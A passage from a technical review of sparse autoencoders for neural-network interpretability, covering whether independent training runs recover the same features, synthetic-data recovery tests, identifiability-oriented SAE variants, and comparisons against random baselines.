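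A second version of the theorem, for nested features, predicts that a general latent that splits as the dictionary grows will return at a still larger size. Peng and colleagues found examples of this. In hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, recovery at every level was best at one of the two largest dictionary sizes. Dorrell proved that a dictionary that is optimal under the l1 penalty can't contain both levels. But Peng and colleagues limit the number of active latents instead, and when feature strengths vary continuously, keeping both levels uses no more active latents than absorption does.

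### Why two runs can disagree

Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge on the same features as both amounts grow, provided that all the best solutions contain the same features and training comes close to one of those solutions. If the best solutions differ, the criterion hasn't identified the features, but if training stops short of them, the algorithm may be at fault rather than the criterion.

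In the theory, several solutions are often equally sparse, as with the 21 bases of the weekday circle. Different training runs should then find different directions within the same subspace. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues that found this pattern. The features that changed between runs added little to the reconstruction and clustered in low-dimensional subspaces that stayed the same. Better training can't make such features reproducible, because the objective has nearly the same value whichever ones a run finds.

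Failed optimization is easier to recognize on artificial data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activation vectors from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave four kinds of SAE the correct width and number of active latents. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent in the BatchTopK SAE.

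The TopK result shows that the data contained enough information to find the features, so the other three designs probably failed because of their design or training. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict per-input limit allows fewer alternative solutions. They then varied how often each feature appeared, from about 0.0003% to 6% of inputs. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other designs recovered 7 to 9%, mainly the most frequent ones.

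A trained SAE can also keep traces of its random starting weights. Korznikov and colleagues monitored a JumpReLU SAE during training and found that most decoder directions were still close to their starting values after 10% of training. By then the SAE already explained 82% of the variance, compared with about 86% at the end. Such traces would lower the measured agreement even between latents that respond to the same feature. If two latents each have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature and the rest of each direction is random, their cosine with each other is only about 0.36, and they would count as different features under Paulo and Belrose's rule. Agreement would rise as further training removed the random part, consistent with the rise Paulo and Belrose observed.

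The encoder can fail even when the dictionary is right. A standard encoder computes each latent from one linear function of the activation vector, without accounting for what the other latents already explain. For example, the earlier dictionary has four axes e₁, …, e₄ and a fifth direction b almost halfway between e₁ and e₂. The vector e₁ + e₂ has only one code with two active latents, e₁ and e₂. But its projection onto b is 1.41, while its projections onto e₁ and e₂ are both 1. An encoder that keeps the two largest projections therefore selects b and only one of the correct latents. Training can adjust the encoder's weights, but the same weights have to work for every combination of features.

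### How much the repairs help

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines an SAE as nearly identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data give nearly the same dictionary and the same codes, up to order and sign. The definition includes the codes because a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes. For example, if a dictionary has four different directions in one plane, two encoders can reconstruct the same point equally well from different pairs of them.

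They made three changes to a TopK SAE, each added to the ones before. The first lets latents be negative, so one latent can cover a direction and its opposite. The second penalizes overlap between the directions of latents that are likely to be active together. The third replaces the encoder with one that refines its code over five steps, taking into account which latents are already active.

The table shows how well independent runs agreed. "Directions" is the average cosine between matched latents. "Codes" is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one. The artificial data came from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, and the SAEs also had 4,096 latents.

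| SAE | Artificial: directions | Artificial: codes | Pythia-160M: directions | Pythia-160M: codes | DINOv2: directions | DINOv2: codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| + negative latents | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| + overlap penalty | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| + multistep encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.36 |

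The artificial data partly explains the large gain from negative latents. The strengths were positive and negative equally often, so an SAE with only non-negative latents would have needed 8,192 of them to represent 4,096 directions. On Pythia the gain was smaller but still substantial. Of the 40 latents active on each input, about 23 matched between runs at an overlap of 0.40, and about 31 at 0.63.

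To test whether the encoder was limiting the overlap between codes, Nelson and colleagues replaced it with a form of matching pursuit, a multistep encoder, and kept the learned dictionary. On the artificial data, this raised the overlap from 0.49 to 0.91 for the SAE with negative latents. The dictionaries were therefore good enough, and the simple encoder had caused most of the low overlap.

On real activations, the multistep encoder gave the best reconstruction but less agreement between runs than the original TopK SAE. Nelson and colleagues conclude that optimization is probably the main remaining barrier. However, the lower agreement could also occur if there are several equally good solutions, because a more flexible encoder can reach more of them. Matching pursuit also produced less consistent codes than the SAE's own encoder on Pythia, with an overlap of 0.40 instead of 0.63 for the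 version with negative latents. A simple encoder may sometimes help runs agree by making the same approximation each time.

They also prove that two SAEs will nearly agree if both reconstruct the data almost perfectly, their codes are varied enough, and the latents active on any two inputs have nearly perpendicular directions. Unlike the spark, this last condition can be estimated from data, because it covers only combinations of latents that occur. But the guarantee becomes tight only as the reconstruction error approaches zero, and on Pythia and DINOv2 the squared error was between 0.15 and 0.24 for activation vectors of length 1.

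Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, extend the Matryoshka design. In their ordered SAEs, the first latent must reconstruct the activations as well as it can on its own, as must the first two together, the first three together, and so on. They tested this on artificial data with 100 directions in 80 dimensions and five active at a time. Compared with ordinary SAEs, ordered SAEs raised the average cosine between matched latents in different runs from 0.57 to 0.66, and the average cosine with the true directions from 0.48 to 0.81.

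The improvement didn't fully carry over to Gemma-2-2B. Ordered SAEs with 4,096 latents agreed with one another less overall than Matryoshka SAEs did. They agreed more on the earliest latents, but this advantage disappeared at some point between comparing the first 1,024 latents and comparing the first 2,048. The Gemma experiments also left out a procedure used in the artificial test, which froze latents one after another during training. The order of the latents became more consistent, but order is one of the harmless ambiguities, and matching removes it.

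Wang and colleagues offer a proof that if sparse codes are unique, the optimal ordered dictionary consists of the true directions, sorted by frequency. This can't hold for every weighting of the partial reconstructions. Suppose two directions are 60 degrees apart and each occurs alone, with strength 1, on half of the inputs. With the true dictionary, the average squared error is 0.5 when only the first latent is available and zero when both are. If the first latent instead lies halfway between the two directions, the error is 0.25 in both cases. This dictionary therefore has a lower weighted error than the true one if the one-latent reconstruction gets more than half of the weight. Matryoshka SAEs can mix features for the same reason.

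### Agreement on the wrong features

If the data and the criterion determine a single dictionary, two runs that return different dictionaries can't both be right. SAE runs must therefore agree if they have identified the features, but they can also agree on the wrong ones. In Wang and colleagues' artificial test, ordinary SAEs had an average cosine of 0.57 with one another and 0.48 with the true directions. PCA returns the same axes every time if the variances along them differ, but those axes usually aren't the sources.

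The sparsity criterion can produce the same mistake on every run. For the two on/off sources that are each on 80% of the time, even a perfect algorithm would always return a mixture. Similarly, every run might find "giraffe" and "elephant" in the animal-drawing network, although its later layers compute only with attributes. Agreement between runs doesn't refute the objection that SAEs find structure in the data instead of the computation, because the runs use the same data.

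Changing the data is a stricter test than changing the starting weights, because a latent that represents an accidental combination in one collection of text is less likely to reappear in another. The 26 to 59% overlap that Peng and colleagues found is therefore stronger evidence than the same overlap between two runs on identical data would be. But some combinations are common in almost all text, and a latent for one of them could also pass this test. To show that the network uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and observe the effect on later layers.

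### Comparisons with random baselines

Researchers often justify an SAE's features by showing that they are interpretable, predict known properties of the input, or allow targeted changes to the network's output. Korznikov and colleagues applied these tests to SAEs with random parts. One baseline fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained only the rest of the SAE. Another fixed the encoder directions instead. A third trained the decoder directions but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or higher.

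The table gives their results, averaged over three runs, for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and about 160 active at a time, trained on 500 million activation vectors from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The prediction tests measure how accurately one latent or five latents identify a property such as the language of a text, where guessing would score 0.5. The editing test changes one fact about a subject, such as which country a city is in, and checks whether other facts stay the same.

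| Measure | Fully trained | Decoder near random start | Decoder fixed | Encoder fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Prediction from one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Prediction from five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Interpretability scores were also close. A language model wrote a description of each latent and then used it to predict which texts activated the latent. Its predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the SAE whose decoder stayed near its random initial values. With a fixed encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 70%.

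Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these tests don't guarantee that an SAE has found meaningful features. The results support that conclusion, particularly for editing and interpretability. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will predict a given property by chance, so a good score for the best latent is weak evidence about the dictionary as a whole.

Trained SAEs had some advantages over random ones. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. The baseline that did well at editing was clearly worse than the trained SAE at prediction, and the one that came closest at prediction was much worse at editing. Across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, were significantly better at prediction from one latent in 21, and were significantly better at editing in 20.

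The baselines aren't entirely random either. An SAE with a fixed decoder still learns when each latent should be active, and the prediction test depends only on that activity. A decoder kept near its random start can also learn a good deal. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its start can reach a cosine of 0.6 with any feature perpendicular to that start, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A latent can therefore respond strongly to a feature without pointing exactly at it, even if, as Korznikov and colleagues calculate, a given feature has practically no chance of lying within any latent's allowed range.

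Researchers can also apply SAEs to networks with random weights. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Heap and colleagues that found features in such untrained transformers. Finding a feature with an SAE therefore doesn't prove that the network learned it. The feature could still be real, because text is already sparse. Each position contains one token out of tens of thousands, and a random network gives each token its own direction and preserves it through later layers. An SAE can recover those tokens correctly even though the network has learned nothing about them. To credit a feature to training, researchers would need to show that it's absent from the random network or that only the trained network uses it.

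### Choosing a basis by sparsity or by effect

SAEs learn oversized dictionaries, so their failures don't directly test the claim that the sparsest basis separates sources. Sparse component analysis, which Zimnik, Ames and colleagues introduced in 2024 to analyse recordings of many neurons, comes closer to testing it. The method looks for a small set of perpendicular directions that reconstruct the activity and whose coordinates are close to zero most of the time. The team applied it to monkey motor cortex, the worm *C. elegans* and an artificial network trained on several tasks. In monkeys reaching for a target, it separated the activity for preparing the movement from the activity for making it, without any information about when each took place.

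Preparation and movement happen mostly one after the other, like the French text and computer code in the two-line example, so a sparse method can probably separate them. Requiring perpendicular directions rules out many alternative solutions, but the method then can't exactly recover sources whose directions aren't perpendicular.

The local interaction basis, which Bushnaq and colleagues proposed in 2024, selects directions by their effect on the computation instead. It removes directions that don't influence later layers and aligns the rest with the singular vectors of the Jacobian between neighbouring layers. These vectors are perpendicular, and small changes along them have perpendicular effects on the next layer. In small networks trained on modular addition and image classification, the resulting directions interacted more sparsely than PCA directions did. In language models, the method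 didn't substantially improve interpretability or the sparsity of interactions. One possible reason is superposition, because no basis can separate superposed features.
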